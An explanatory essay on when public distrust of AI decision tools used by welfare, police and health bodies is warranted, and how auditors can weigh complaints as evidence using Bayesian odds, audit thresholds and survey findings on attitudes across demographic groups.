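# When public distrust of AI systems is warranted and how oversight should use it

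## What makes distrust warranted and how it can count as evidence

Distrust of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the belief that the system, or the institution that runs it, will not do what it owes the people it affects. Public bodies now use automated systems to decide which welfare claimants to investigate and which reports of child neglect need a visit, and to match faces in a crowd against a police list. "AI" is a loose label for these tools. Some are scoring rules that a clerk could apply by hand, others are statistical models fitted to old case files, and only some are large neural networks that write text or transcribe speech. Many of these tools produce a risk score, a number that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of some outcome.

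A system's affected community is the people it scores, identifies or serves. Many of them knew the institution using the system long before it bought any software. If a police force or welfare office has treated a group badly, members of that group often expect its new tools to do the same. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that much current research aims to inspire trust in AI and so speed its adoption. A smaller body of work examines when people are right to withhold trust and what an outsider could learn from their distrust. Reasonable distrust is not always informative, however. A person can have excellent grounds for expecting the worst of an agency while knowing nothing about whether its latest model works, so an auditor deciding what to inspect has to consider separately whether distrust is reasonable and whether it is informative about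 the system.

### Trust, reliance and commitment

To rely on something, such as a shelf, a train or an alarm clock, is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. Trust is a richer attitude, and Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee. Someone whose coffee fails to keep them awake may reasonably be disappointed, but would be confused to resent the coffee. It makes sense to resent a friend who promised to come along and didn't show up, and the friend owes an apology. Low expectations differ from distrust in the same way. Hawley has low expectations of an ageing car and distrusts certain politicians, but only the distrust amounts to a moral criticism.

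In Hawley's account, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and yet not to rely on them to meet it. Trust pairs the same belief with reliance. The formulation comes from a 2014 article that D'Cruz quotes and examines in *Trust and Distrust*. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be offensive to say that she distrusts them in this respect, since they never undertook to buy it. Commitments in this sense can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and a role can confer them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes, Hawley rejects the idea that trust depends on the other party's motives. That makes her account convenient for thinking about institutions. The law commits a welfare office to paying claimants what it owes them, for example, whether or not there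 is any goodwill behind the payment.

A lack of trust is therefore not always distrust. Trust may be missing because the other party has no commitment to meet, or because there is too little evidence to decide. Hawley reserves "distrust" for cases where a commitment exists and trust would be a mistake. A resident who has never heard of the council's scoring model neither trusts nor distrusts it, but an opinion poll that offers only "trust" and "do not trust" will group that resident with someone whose benefits the model stopped.

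Philosophers have found gaps in Hawley's definition of distrust. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer promises delivery by Christmas and keeps its promises, but who buys from a local shop because she wants to support it. Hilary sees the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, so the definition wrongly counts her as distrusting the retailer. The proposed fix is to count non-reliance as distrust only if it stems from reservations about the other party. This matters whenever officials infer distrust from behaviour, since a claimant may avoid the benefits chatbot only because they like the clerk.

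In a harder case from D'Cruz, a nephew who has just earned a law degree offers to defend a relative in court, and the relative declines, doubting his competence but not his commitment. D'Cruz suggests that this becomes distrust if the nephew is flouting a professional duty to know the limits of his expertise. Much criticism of AI systems could take this form, such as the complaint that a hospital means well but ought to have known that its tool was not ready.

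It is unclear whether anyone can distrust an institution, let alone a machine. Hawley doubted that trust applies to groups, and thought that anger at an organisation is really directed at its individual members or at wider social structures. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts part of this but still defends trust in institutions. He distinguishes trust from mere reliance: a corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to escape punishment without trusting them. For Bennett, trusting a government or a bank means relying on it because of its commitments and its capacity to act on them, neither of which requires feelings. Software makes no commitments, so this account does not work for a model. Paaßen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating distrust as directed at the way a system is used in a particular social setting. On this view, a claimant who distrusts a fraud model believes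 that the agency, acting through the model, will fail to do what it owes.

### King's distrust and a reply to it

Krishnamurthy's *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust* defines distrust as the confident belief that a person, a group or an institution will not act justly. It draws this definition from Martin Luther King Jr.'s book *Why We Can't Wait* and the letter he wrote in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in April 1963, after police arrested him for defying a court order against demonstrations. The letter replied to eight clergymen who had urged Black citizens to withdraw their support from the protests. King mainly criticized white moderates, who agreed that segregation was wrong but did nothing about it. He credited them with goodwill and attributed their passivity mostly to fear and a failure to understand. Distrust of this kind therefore doesn't require a belief in malice,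 so it can apply to an agency that misjudges people through a scoring model without anyone wishing them harm.

King expected Bull Connor, Birmingham's police commissioner, to show some restraint in public, but still did not trust him, because the restraint was a tactic for defeating the protests and preserving segregation. On this view, trusting someone requires believing that they will act justly and for the right reasons. An agency that corrects its model only while journalists are watching might therefore behave exactly as predicted without earning trust.

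Krishnamurthy chose this definition because it is politically useful, and does not offer it as the only sound analysis of the word. It is useful because distrust in this sense can protect minorities. King's supporters were confident that white citizens and officials would not act on their own, so they turned to boycotts, sit-ins and marches, which checked a majority that could otherwise have ignored them. Krishnamurthy distinguishes distrust between citizens from "vertical" distrust between citizens and institutions. Public uses of AI mostly provoke vertical distrust.

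Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, agrees that distrust can be useful in these ways but doubts that a belief can have these effects. People have little control over their beliefs, and someone can believe an institution is unjust but keep relying on it out of apathy. Matthes therefore prefers Hawley's account with resentment added, because people can decide not to rely on someone, and anger moves them to act. On this account, distrust is appropriate only if the distrusted party has a relevant commitment. King's distrust was appropriate because the police and the government had a commitment to treat citizens equally, whereas a white citizen who "distrusts" other whites for not favouring their own race is wrong to, since other whites have no commitment to do so. Matthes adds that if distrust were valuable only for its effects, it would be no different from police brutality,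 which also drove people into the movement. Matthes sees a habit of not relying blindly on officials as itself part of a working democracy.

The test of appropriateness is worth keeping, but the requirement of non-reliance should be dropped, at least for people whom public agencies score. A mother who lives on housing benefit cannot stop relying on the office that pays it, even if she is certain that its fraud model will misjudge her. Hawley points out that people with few resources may have to trust because they have no alternative, and Matthes concedes in a footnote that someone can believe a political system is unjust and still rely on it for social services. If distrust required non-reliance, the people most exposed to a system would not count as distrusting it. Distrust is therefore better understood as the belief that a person, institution or system will not do what it owes you, whether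 or not you can act on that belief.

D'Cruz objects that Krishnamurthy's definition of distrust requires a prediction about a particular act, whereas a patient may distrust a doctor out of a vague suspicion that the doctor is inattentive or close to drug companies, without expecting any particular lapse. Both attitudes surely count as distrust, but they differ greatly in how other people can use them.

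### When distrust is reasonable

Distrust is warranted when the person who holds it has good reasons for it, whether or not the feared failure turns out to be real. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Trudy Govier's list of such reasons, which includes lies, broken promises, manipulation, corruption, incompetence and a lack of concern for the people affected. Most of these are matters of record, and a community can know an agency's record well without having seen an error rate.

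Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, asks what it takes to trust responsibly. A person who ignores evidence or neglects to look for it trusts irresponsibly, and how much they ought to look depends on the stakes. But the conditions for responsible trust are largely social. When scientists produce powerful knowledge in isolation from a marginalised community, its members may have no good basis for trusting the institutions involved. Grasswick calls this an epistemic (knowledge-related) trust injustice, and part of the harm is that people cannot use knowledge that others have produced. Grasswick writes about science, but the argument readily applies to automated decisions. An agency that consults nobody and publishes nothing gives the public no good basis for trust, so it is itself responsible for the suspicion it calls irrational.

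Publishing and consulting may still not be enough. Guidelines for trustworthy AI typically list properties that a system should have. The European Union's list includes human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Paaßen and colleagues ask readers to imagine a system that meets every item on such a list and estimates a person's future risk of illness. A health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. The customer still has reason to distrust it. The insurer would profit from overestimating risk, whether or not it does so. The customer cannot see enough of how the scoring works, and perhaps no machine should make a decision with such stakes. More disclosure might make the scoring clearer, but no change to the software would remove the insurer's incentive or settle who should make the decision.

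Paaßen and colleagues strengthen the point with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which is possible damage from one's own decision, and danger, which is possible damage from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the score, while the customer, who had no say in that decision, faces a danger. A certificate can make the insurer's decision more prudent without giving the customer any part in it.

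They also qualify their idea. Nobody can doubt everything at once, so each instance of distrust relies on trust in something else. A physician who overrules a diagnostic tool trusts clinical experience, and a citizen may trust newspaper reports of racially biased software. Whether the distrust is healthy depends on what that something else is. This is the article's most useful point for anyone assessing a complaint, because it suggests asking where the belief comes from and whether that source has any contact with the system in question.

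A claimant whom an agency wrongly accused of fraud some years ago has good reason to distrust its new model. But that one accusation, which a human official may have made, is not enough to establish that the model flags innocent people too often. Acting on the distrust may also be unwise. If the claimant doesn't apply for support, they may lose it even though the model might not have flagged their application. The consequences can be more serious in medicine, where patients with good reason for suspicion go without care that would have helped them. Distrust can also be unreasonable but correct, as when a baseless rumour about a model happens to be true.

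### Three views of what distrust is for

On the perception-problem view, distrust mostly reflects missing information, and the remedy is explanation, assurance and good experience. The view is respectable. Few people can inspect a model, and scandals get more attention than years of correct decisions, so public fear can easily exceed what the facts support. A sound system that people refuse to use helps nobody. If users could see how the cases a model gets right differ from those it gets wrong, their trust would follow its performance, and engineers can work toward that. Paaßen and colleagues consider an impatient version of this view as an objection to their own position, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They reply that the delay is worthwhile, given the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance. Their reply is more convincing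 for a speculative fraud model than for a tool that finds tumours.

The evidence view holds that distrust can indicate real failures and should prompt a check. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues give this view a strong political form in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*. They begin from the philosopher Annette Baier's description of trust as accepting vulnerability to others. A person without savings or social standing may not recover from a betrayal that someone with them could withstand, so two people can reasonably take different attitudes to the same system. This would also help explain why surveys find that trust in AI varies across the population.

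Knowles and colleagues then argue that many systems sort people into the deserving and the undeserving. They adapt the work of the sociologist Herbert Gans, who described how an "undeserving poor" is useful to everyone else, for instance as a scapegoat for social problems and as a source of jobs for those who manage them. One of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that combed government databases for possible benefit fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. They conclude that distrust from the people subjected to such systems "signals a social justice issue that needs attending to", and that the field should try to understand this distrust rather than eliminate it. They call their discussion speculative and make no claim about how common such attitudes are.

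Knowles and colleagues say that people need no direct experience of a biased system to distrust it, because lived experience of a callous institution is cause enough. That seems right as an account of when distrust is warranted. But distrust that rests entirely on an institution's past would exist whether the new model was faulty or sound, so it cannot help anyone tell which it is. Knowles and colleagues do not address this difficulty. They could answer that the institution needs examining, not the model, and often they would be correct. But an auditor with one model to examine still needs to know how much a given complaint should change the odds that the model is faulty.

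On the refusal view, an affected community may reject a system even if it passes its tests. Knowles and colleagues touch on this view when they cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's phrase "informed refusal" and call for real opportunities for the public to reject AI. Paaßen and colleagues come close to it when they count the wish to assert one's autonomy against automation among the things that can justify distrust. Someone who objects to any machine having a say in whether a child stays with its parents would object even to an accurate one, so a low error rate doesn't answer the objection. Nor is the objection evidence that the error rate is high. Whether it should give a community a veto is a question about who holds authority, and estimating how often the system errs does little to settle that.

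### How a complaint shifts the odds

Probability theory does have a rule for the evidence view, known as Bayes's rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is the case divided by the chance that it is not. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the system is failing before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is failing than if it is not.

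Specific distrust can be stronger evidence of failure than general distrust. General distrust is directed at an institution or AI as a whole, while specific distrust names a system and a way it fails, such as treating a late form as proof of an undeclared job, so someone can check it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10% of systems of some type have a serious failure, so the odds of failure are 1:9. If general distrust arises for 80% of the failing systems and 40% of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Observing it raises the odds to 2:9, an 18% chance of failure. If a specific complaint arises for 50% of failing systems and 5% of sound ones, the ratio is 10, and observing it raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a 53% chance of failure.

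Counting systems gives the same result. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are failing and 900 are sound. People express general distrust of 80 failing systems and 360 sound ones, so 80 of the 440 distrusted systems, or about 18%, are failing. They make the specific complaint about 50 failing systems and 45 sound ones, so just over half of the 95 systems complained about are failing. General distrust catches more of the failures, but it is much weaker evidence because it is also common when nothing is wrong. Distrust that people would voice in the same way whatever the system did has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability of failure at 10%. The example is generous to general distrust because it assumes that failures increase it somewhat.

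If an agency has misused earlier systems, an auditor may reasonably start with a 25% chance that its next one is failing, instead of 10%. The same history also makes the community distrustful, so the auditor would count it twice by updating on the community's general distrust with a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the chance to 40%. The auditor has to ask how much likelier the distrust is under a failing system than under a sound one, given this history. Among people whom the agency has already harmed, perhaps 90% of failing systems and 85% of sound ones would meet with distrust. The ratio is then barely above 1, and the chance rises from 25% to 26%. A specific complaint that arises from dealings with the new system is a separate observation and keeps most of its value as evidence.

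Repeated complaints can mislead in the same way. Two independent complaints, each with a ratio of 10, raise the original 10% to 92%. If the second person only repeated what they had read about the first person's experience, the second complaint adds nothing and the figure stays at 53%. Real cases usually fall between these two. A hundred posts that trace back to one newspaper article are roughly as much evidence as the article alone. But when three people in different towns who have never met describe the same odd error, their reports are much stronger evidence than their number suggests.

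Complaints are also subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who complain or answer questions differ from everyone affected. Suppose a fraud model screens 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 are cheating. It catches 80 of the cheats. Its false positive rate, the share of honest claimants it wrongly flags, is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest people. Honest people then make up 86% of everyone it flags. Each of the 495 has a true grievance, and the agency can truthfully reply that the model leaves 95% of honest claimants alone. Their complaints establish that the model makes mistakes, which was to be expected. Showing that it is unfair to some group would require comparing false positive rates between groups, and the complainants cannot do that because they do not know whom the model passed over.

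Selection can also hide a failure. In the original example, the absence of any specific complaint lowers the chance of failure from 10% to about 5.5%. Suppose instead that claimants fear losing their benefits if they speak up, and complaints fall to a fifth of their former frequency, arising for 10% of failing systems and 1% of sound ones. The ratio for a complaint is still 10, so a complaint deserves as much weight as before. But silence now lowers the chance of failure only to about 9%, so an agency whose clients are afraid to complain can take almost no reassurance from it.

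### When to audit and when to halt

An audit is a structured check of a system's data, design or results against a stated standard. Whether to carry one out depends on its cost and the harm it could prevent, as well as the probability that the system is failing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit costs 200,000, has a 70% chance of finding a failure if there is one, and averts 2,000,000 of harm if it finds one. If *p* is the probability that the system is failing, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.7 × 2,000,000, or 1,400,000 × *p*. This exceeds the cost when *p* is above one in seven, about 14%.

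At the starting figure of 10%, the audit loses 60,000 on average. At 18% it gains about 55,000, and at 53% about 537,000. So even general distrust can justify an audit, provided its ratio is 2 and nobody has counted the same history twice. But the margin is thin. If the audit cost 300,000, the threshold would be 21%, and only the specific complaint would meet it. With a specific complaint, auditors also know where to look. If that raised their chance of finding a real failure from 70% to 90%, the audit at its original price would be worthwhile above 11%.

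A clean audit does not rule out the complaint either. An audit that misses 30% of failures and never reports a false one has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 when it finds nothing. If a specific complaint has raised the odds of a failure to 10 to 9, a clean audit lowers them to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. That is still two and a half times the chance before the complaint, so it is not unreasonable for people to remain suspicious. A second audit that uses different methods may well be worth commissioning.

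Halting a useful system takes stronger grounds than auditing it, because halting a sound system forfeits its benefits. Suppose a sound system brings 3,000,000 of benefit over the period in question and a failing one does 2,000,000 of net harm. If *p* is the probability that the system is failing, halting is better only when *p* × 2,000,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 3,000,000, which requires *p* to be above 60%. The specific complaint, at 53%, justifies an audit several times over but does not justify halting the system.

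That verdict depends on counting a unit of harm and a unit of benefit equally, no matter who receives them. The argument about vulnerability from Knowles and colleagues applies directly here, because the savings from a fraud model go to the treasury while the harm falls on claimants who may lose their rent money and who never chose the risk. If a regulator decides that harm to such people should count double, the threshold for halting falls from 60% to 43%, and the same complaint, with the same evidence, is enough to stop the system while the auditors work.

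## Who distrusts AI and what studies say about the reasons

Using distrust as evidence requires knowing who holds it and where it comes from. Opinion polls cover the most people. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

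The share of adults concerned about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. McClain and Park describe a steady rise from 37% in 2021, but almost all of the increase came in that one step. The 2021 figure is also a poor baseline because, as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records, the question was worded differently that year. Although the overall share has barely changed since 2023, by 2026 it had risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

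An auditor can learn almost nothing from the 52% figure, because people can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. In the same poll, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who fears that AI will do their job well enough to replace them is concerned because they think it works. A claimant whom a fraud model has wrongly accused would probably also say they were concerned, but because the model got their case wrong.

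Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Changes in the technology can hardly explain these opposite shifts. Much of this distrust is therefore a general distrust of government that depends on who holds office.

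Respondents also have particular products in mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology people first think of as AI, about three in ten named chatbots, about one in ten named robots or science fiction, and others named image generators or search engines. None of the answers they describe is a tool that a public body uses to score people. About half of US adults never use chatbots, and the major reason they give most often is a lack of interest, ahead of privacy and accuracy, so avoiding a product does not reveal distrust of it.

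### Attitudes by gender, disability and race

Oliver Haimson studies technology and marginalised communities at the University of Michigan. According to The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI?*, he began studying attitudes to AI after participants in another of his projects kept expressing scepticism about it unprompted. He and three colleagues then surveyed 742 people in the US. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) explains that the survey combined a nationally representative sample with extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority respondents. The extra respondents make comparisons between groups more reliable, but they also mean that the full sample does not represent the US population, although the university's press release implies that it does.

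The questions covered people's overall opinion of AI, how much they expected it to help in their lives or jobs, and their plans to use it. Answers ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable. The averages below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI. "Cisgender" describes people whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth.

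| Group | Average score | Difference | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | 3.84 | −1.28 | everyone else |
| Transgender | 4.12 | −1.00 | cisgender people |
| Disabled | 4.68 | −0.46 | nondisabled people |
| Women | 4.96 | −0.36 | men |
| People of colour | 5.15 | +0.41 | white people |
| Black | 5.26 | +0.52 | white people |

The differences are in scale points and don't account for how much people within each group disagreed. Still, the averages are milder than the publicity from the University of Michigan School of Information, whose release *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI as feeling like a threat to many marginalised Americans. Nonbinary people averaged slightly below 4, the neutral point on the scale, and transgender people slightly above it, while every other group in the table leaned towards approval. The gap between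 Black and white respondents was a little larger than the gap between disabled and nondisabled people, and in the opposite direction.

Haimson links the negative scores to harm. Face recognition often misclassifies transgender and nonbinary people, and software that sorts everyone into fixed categories will tend to fail those who do not fit them. This is plausible and would explain why nonbinary people had the lowest scores. But the attitude questions measure optimism and intended use, so they do not show whether respondents had been misclassified themselves, had read about such cases, or disliked the technology for unrelated reasons.

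*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a smaller study, examined how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice. Only 33% of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83% of everyone else. The transgender group contained only about twenty people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, though its direction agrees with Haimson's. Of 13 participants with negative views, six did not connect their scepticism with any particular tool or experience. One transgender respondent had never used a chatbot and expected to feel very negative about using one. Such general distrust may be reasonable, but it does not identify a specific fault that anyone could investigate.

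### A survey of 58 Black women

Zarah Guillemet was a high school student in Los Angeles when she began asking her family about AI. In *Measuring Black women's trust in AI* (2025), a podcast from the think tank Brookings, she recalls relatives telling her that the technology was not designed for people like them. She and Raj Korpan, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, surveyed 58 Black women about trust in AI in February and March 2025. They describe the results as preliminary in *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025).

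Of the women surveyed, 94% were impressed by what AI can do, 81% thought it had many beneficial applications and 73% wanted to use it in their jobs. But 53% were anxious about its future use, and support was lower when they were asked about specific users. Only 15% supported its use by law enforcement and 42% by the military. Only 6% believed that organisations use AI ethically, and 45% believed that its creators do not care about their community's well-being. Women who reported harm from institutions, particularly the police and organisations that collect data, were much more likely to mistrust AI.

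The researchers recruited participants through community and personal networks and offered a place in a raffle for a $20 gift card. The sample of 58 was therefore not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points on a result near 50%. People who know one another tend to share opinions, and those who know the researchers may share theirs. The 15% who supported police use were about nine women. Some of the other 85% may have been neutral, since the five-point answer scale had a middle option. Because everyone surveyed was a Black woman, the results cannot show whether Black men or white women would have answered differently.

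The link between harm and mistrust may not be causal. The article calls mistrust of institutions the "primary driver" of scepticism, but Korpan more accurately says on the podcast that correlation is not causation. Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so a generally pessimistic outlook could have produced high scores on each. The survey does suggest a hypothesis that larger studies could test, that people can like the technology and still distrust the institutions that use it.

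### Why Black respondents may be more positive

That hypothesis may help to explain Haimson's result on race, which surprised his team. The result was probably not due to chance, since *From tools to thieves* (2025), a separate study that collected the metaphors people use for AI, also found that Black participants trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it.

Familiarity with AI could explain some of the gap. JFF's *AI for Economic Opportunity Black Workers and Learners* (2025), from a US workforce non-profit, reports that Black workers and students are more familiar with AI than average, use it more and are more optimistic about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who were more familiar with the technology supported it more. But the causation may run the other way, since people who like AI have more reason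 to learn about it. The metaphors also fit this explanation poorly, because non-white participants were more likely to liken AI to a "genie" or a "god", which suggests awe at its power more than familiarity with its record.

Another proposal is "Black optimism", which Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025) summarises as the view that marginalised communities may treat technology as a means of empowerment. Haimson writes similarly of a pragmatic or hopeful openness. Both phrases describe the attitude well without explaining its origin.

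The wording of the questions probably matters more. People who hear "AI" and think of a chatbot are rating something they can choose to use and stop using, unlike a face recognition camera. An average over all uses can easily hide strong distrust of a few. In Guillemet and Korpan's survey, most of the women saw benefits in AI, but few supported its use by the police. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a 2023 study in which Black respondents worried more than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks.

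Some people may also view AI favourably because they compare it with human decision-makers. *Promise or Peril?* reports on workshops with 18 Black adults who were cautiously optimistic about AI in health care, partly because a second opinion from a machine might make an unjust system somewhat fairer. Even a mediocre algorithm might appeal to someone if the alternative is an official who has treated them badly before.

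Experiments give some support to the idea that people are more open to algorithms when they are worried about human bias. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who had read about unequal medical outcomes became more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first. In the seven studies in *Assumptions about algorithms' capacity for discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022), people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they expected discrimination. They assumed that algorithms were more accurate and less emotional than human evaluators. In the survey experiment in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller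 and Keiser, 2021), Black respondents viewed automated decisions more favourably when the police force they were shown lacked Black officers.

These experiments mostly asked people to react to imagined situations, and people who prefer an algorithm to a biased official may trust neither. There is also some contrary evidence from Guillemet and Korpan's survey, in which two thirds of the women would rather deal with a human than an AI for routine tasks, although these may not be the tasks where they expect discrimination.

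If the comparison with biased officials explains part of the result, it also shows why low distrust is weak evidence of safety. The participants in Jago and Laurin's studies favoured the algorithm because of what they assumed about algorithms in general, and they would have assumed the same about a biased one. Bias may even attract less protest once it is automated. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less angry when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they did not think of the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the employer responsible. Haimson rightly concludes from the survey that positive attitudes among Black respondents do not suggest that AI is working well for Black communities. A regulator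 who audited only the systems that people complain about would miss some of the worst ones.

### Contact with police and other institutions

*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 news articles, opinion pieces and policy reports with 91 research papers. The public texts attributed harm from AI to history and to how institutions work, whereas the research papers generally attributed it only to datasets. Journalists and think tanks produced much of the public material, so it is not a direct record of community opinion. But sociologists had studied distrust of institutions in Black communities for decades before chatbots existed.

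One of their central ideas is legal cynicism, the belief that the law and those who enforce it are illegitimate, unresponsive and unable to keep people safe. Sampson and Bartusch (1998), in *Legal Cynicism and (Subcultural?) Tolerance of Deviance*, analysed interviews with 8,782 residents of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods. Black and Latino residents were less tolerant of crime and violence than white residents. But cynicism about the law was higher in very poor neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for crime rates and for who lived there. Neighbourhood poverty helped to explain why Black residents were more cynical. Distrust of the police therefore did not come from indifference to crime, since people wanted the protection the police owed them but did not expect to get it.

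In *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, Brayne (2014) examined what people do about such expectations, using two long-running US surveys of young people with 15,170 and 8,894 respondents. People whom the police had stopped or arrested, or whom courts had convicted or imprisoned, were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records. They were no less likely to take part in civic or religious groups. This suggests that they were not simply withdrawing from society, since they would then presumably have avoided church as well. However, the data are observational, and people who have had contact with the police may differ from others in ways the surveys did not record.

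If Brayne is right, a model trained on hospital or bank records will have less data on people who avoid hospitals and banks. Polls may have a similar gap, since someone who does not want to be on file with a clinic is unlikely to join a survey panel. The most distrustful people would then be missing from the figures on distrust. Surveys of minorities can be unreliable for other reasons too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes two sets of results that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%, with no such discrepancy for the European majority.

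Researchers disagree about whether distrust also stops people from calling the police. In October 2004 off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and a newspaper published the story the following February. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, compared emergency calls before and after publication, allowing for crime levels and earlier calling patterns. They estimated that the story led to about 22,200 fewer calls, with more than half of the drop in Black neighbourhoods.

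In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob (2020) challenged the estimate by Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk. He argued that the result depended on an extreme value in the last week of the data, 47 weeks after the story appeared. Without that week, the effect was no longer statistically significant. He also found no drop in calls, in Black neighbourhoods or elsewhere, when he used methods that focused on the weeks close to publication. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk replied in the same issue of the journal and stood by their conclusion that police violence had reduced reporting.

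Zoorob's criticism is serious because an effect of this size should not depend on one week, and if the story caused the drop, some of it should be visible soon after publication. Milwaukee alone is therefore weak support for the claim. A later paper, *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2021), has a better design. It compares the number of emergency calls in eight US cities with the number of gunshots detected by microphones, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to call. Calls per gunshot fell sharply in both white and non-white neighbourhoods after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Gunfire rose that summer, which would lower the ratio by itself, but the number of calls also fell.

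A fall in complaints about an AI system, like a fall in emergency calls, can mean that less is going wrong or that fewer people are reporting it. An auditor therefore needs to count errors without relying on the people affected to come forward, for example by manually reviewing randomly chosen cases.

### Systems that treat people as suspects

*Humble Machines* (Knowles et al., 2022) proposes that people also distrust AI partly because AI systems seem to distrust them. Lenders use models to look for signs of unreliability, and welfare agencies use them to look for signs of fraud, so an unfavourable decision implies an accusation. The suspicion belongs to the organisation, which decides how the system should weigh its mistakes; Knowles and colleagues do not suppose that software has attitudes.

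Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency loses 900 when it pays a dishonest claimant and counts the harm of turning away an honest one as 100. If *q* is the probability that a claimant is dishonest, refusing has the lower expected loss when *q* × 900 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 100, which happens when *q* is above 10%. The agency will then refuse people who are 89% likely to be honest. If it counted the harm to an honest claimant as 900 too, it would refuse only people who were more likely than not to be dishonest.

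Exaggerated suspicion makes matters worse. Suppose that 5% of claimants are dishonest but the agency believes the figure is 20%. A claimant with nothing unusual in their file should count as a 5% risk, below the 10% threshold for refusal, but the agency treats them as a 20% risk and refuses them. Even if evidence of honesty halves a claimant's odds of cheating, from 1:4 to 1:8, the agency still estimates an 11% risk and refuses them. The high number of refusals then seems to confirm that fraud is common. Knowles and colleagues point out that developers who expect many cheats have little reason to be surprised when their system finds them.

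In one of their examples, Indiana automated its welfare decisions and thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to, some after an error as small as a missing signature. The notices blamed the recipients' "failure to cooperate". In another, the British Post Office introduced faulty accounting software that reported shortfalls at its branches. The Post Office assumed theft, and more than 700 people faced prosecution. Neither case required sophisticated AI. Knowles and colleagues argue that people who go through such experiences come to resent the system and become wary of others like it. They add that people with unusual or difficult lives are often the hardest for a system to interpret, which may also be relevant to the low scores that Haimson found among nonbinary people.

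The proposed remedy, "humble trust", is for developers and the organisations that use their systems to give proper weight to the harm of wrongly distrusting someone. This would lead a system to turn away fewer honest people, as well as improve how it looks to them. But a more lenient threshold for accepting claims would also let more dishonest ones through.

The theory is still a conjecture as an explanation of public distrust. It fits the contrast in Guillemet and Korpan's survey between enthusiasm for AI at work and weak support for its use by the police, but distrust of the police could also explain that contrast. An agency could help separate these explanations by using one model to look for fraud and a similar one to find people who are missing out on benefits. Claimants who distrust the agency because of its past should be wary of both models, while those who mind being accused should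 object mainly to the fraud model.

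## How complaints exposed bias in Dutch student grant checks

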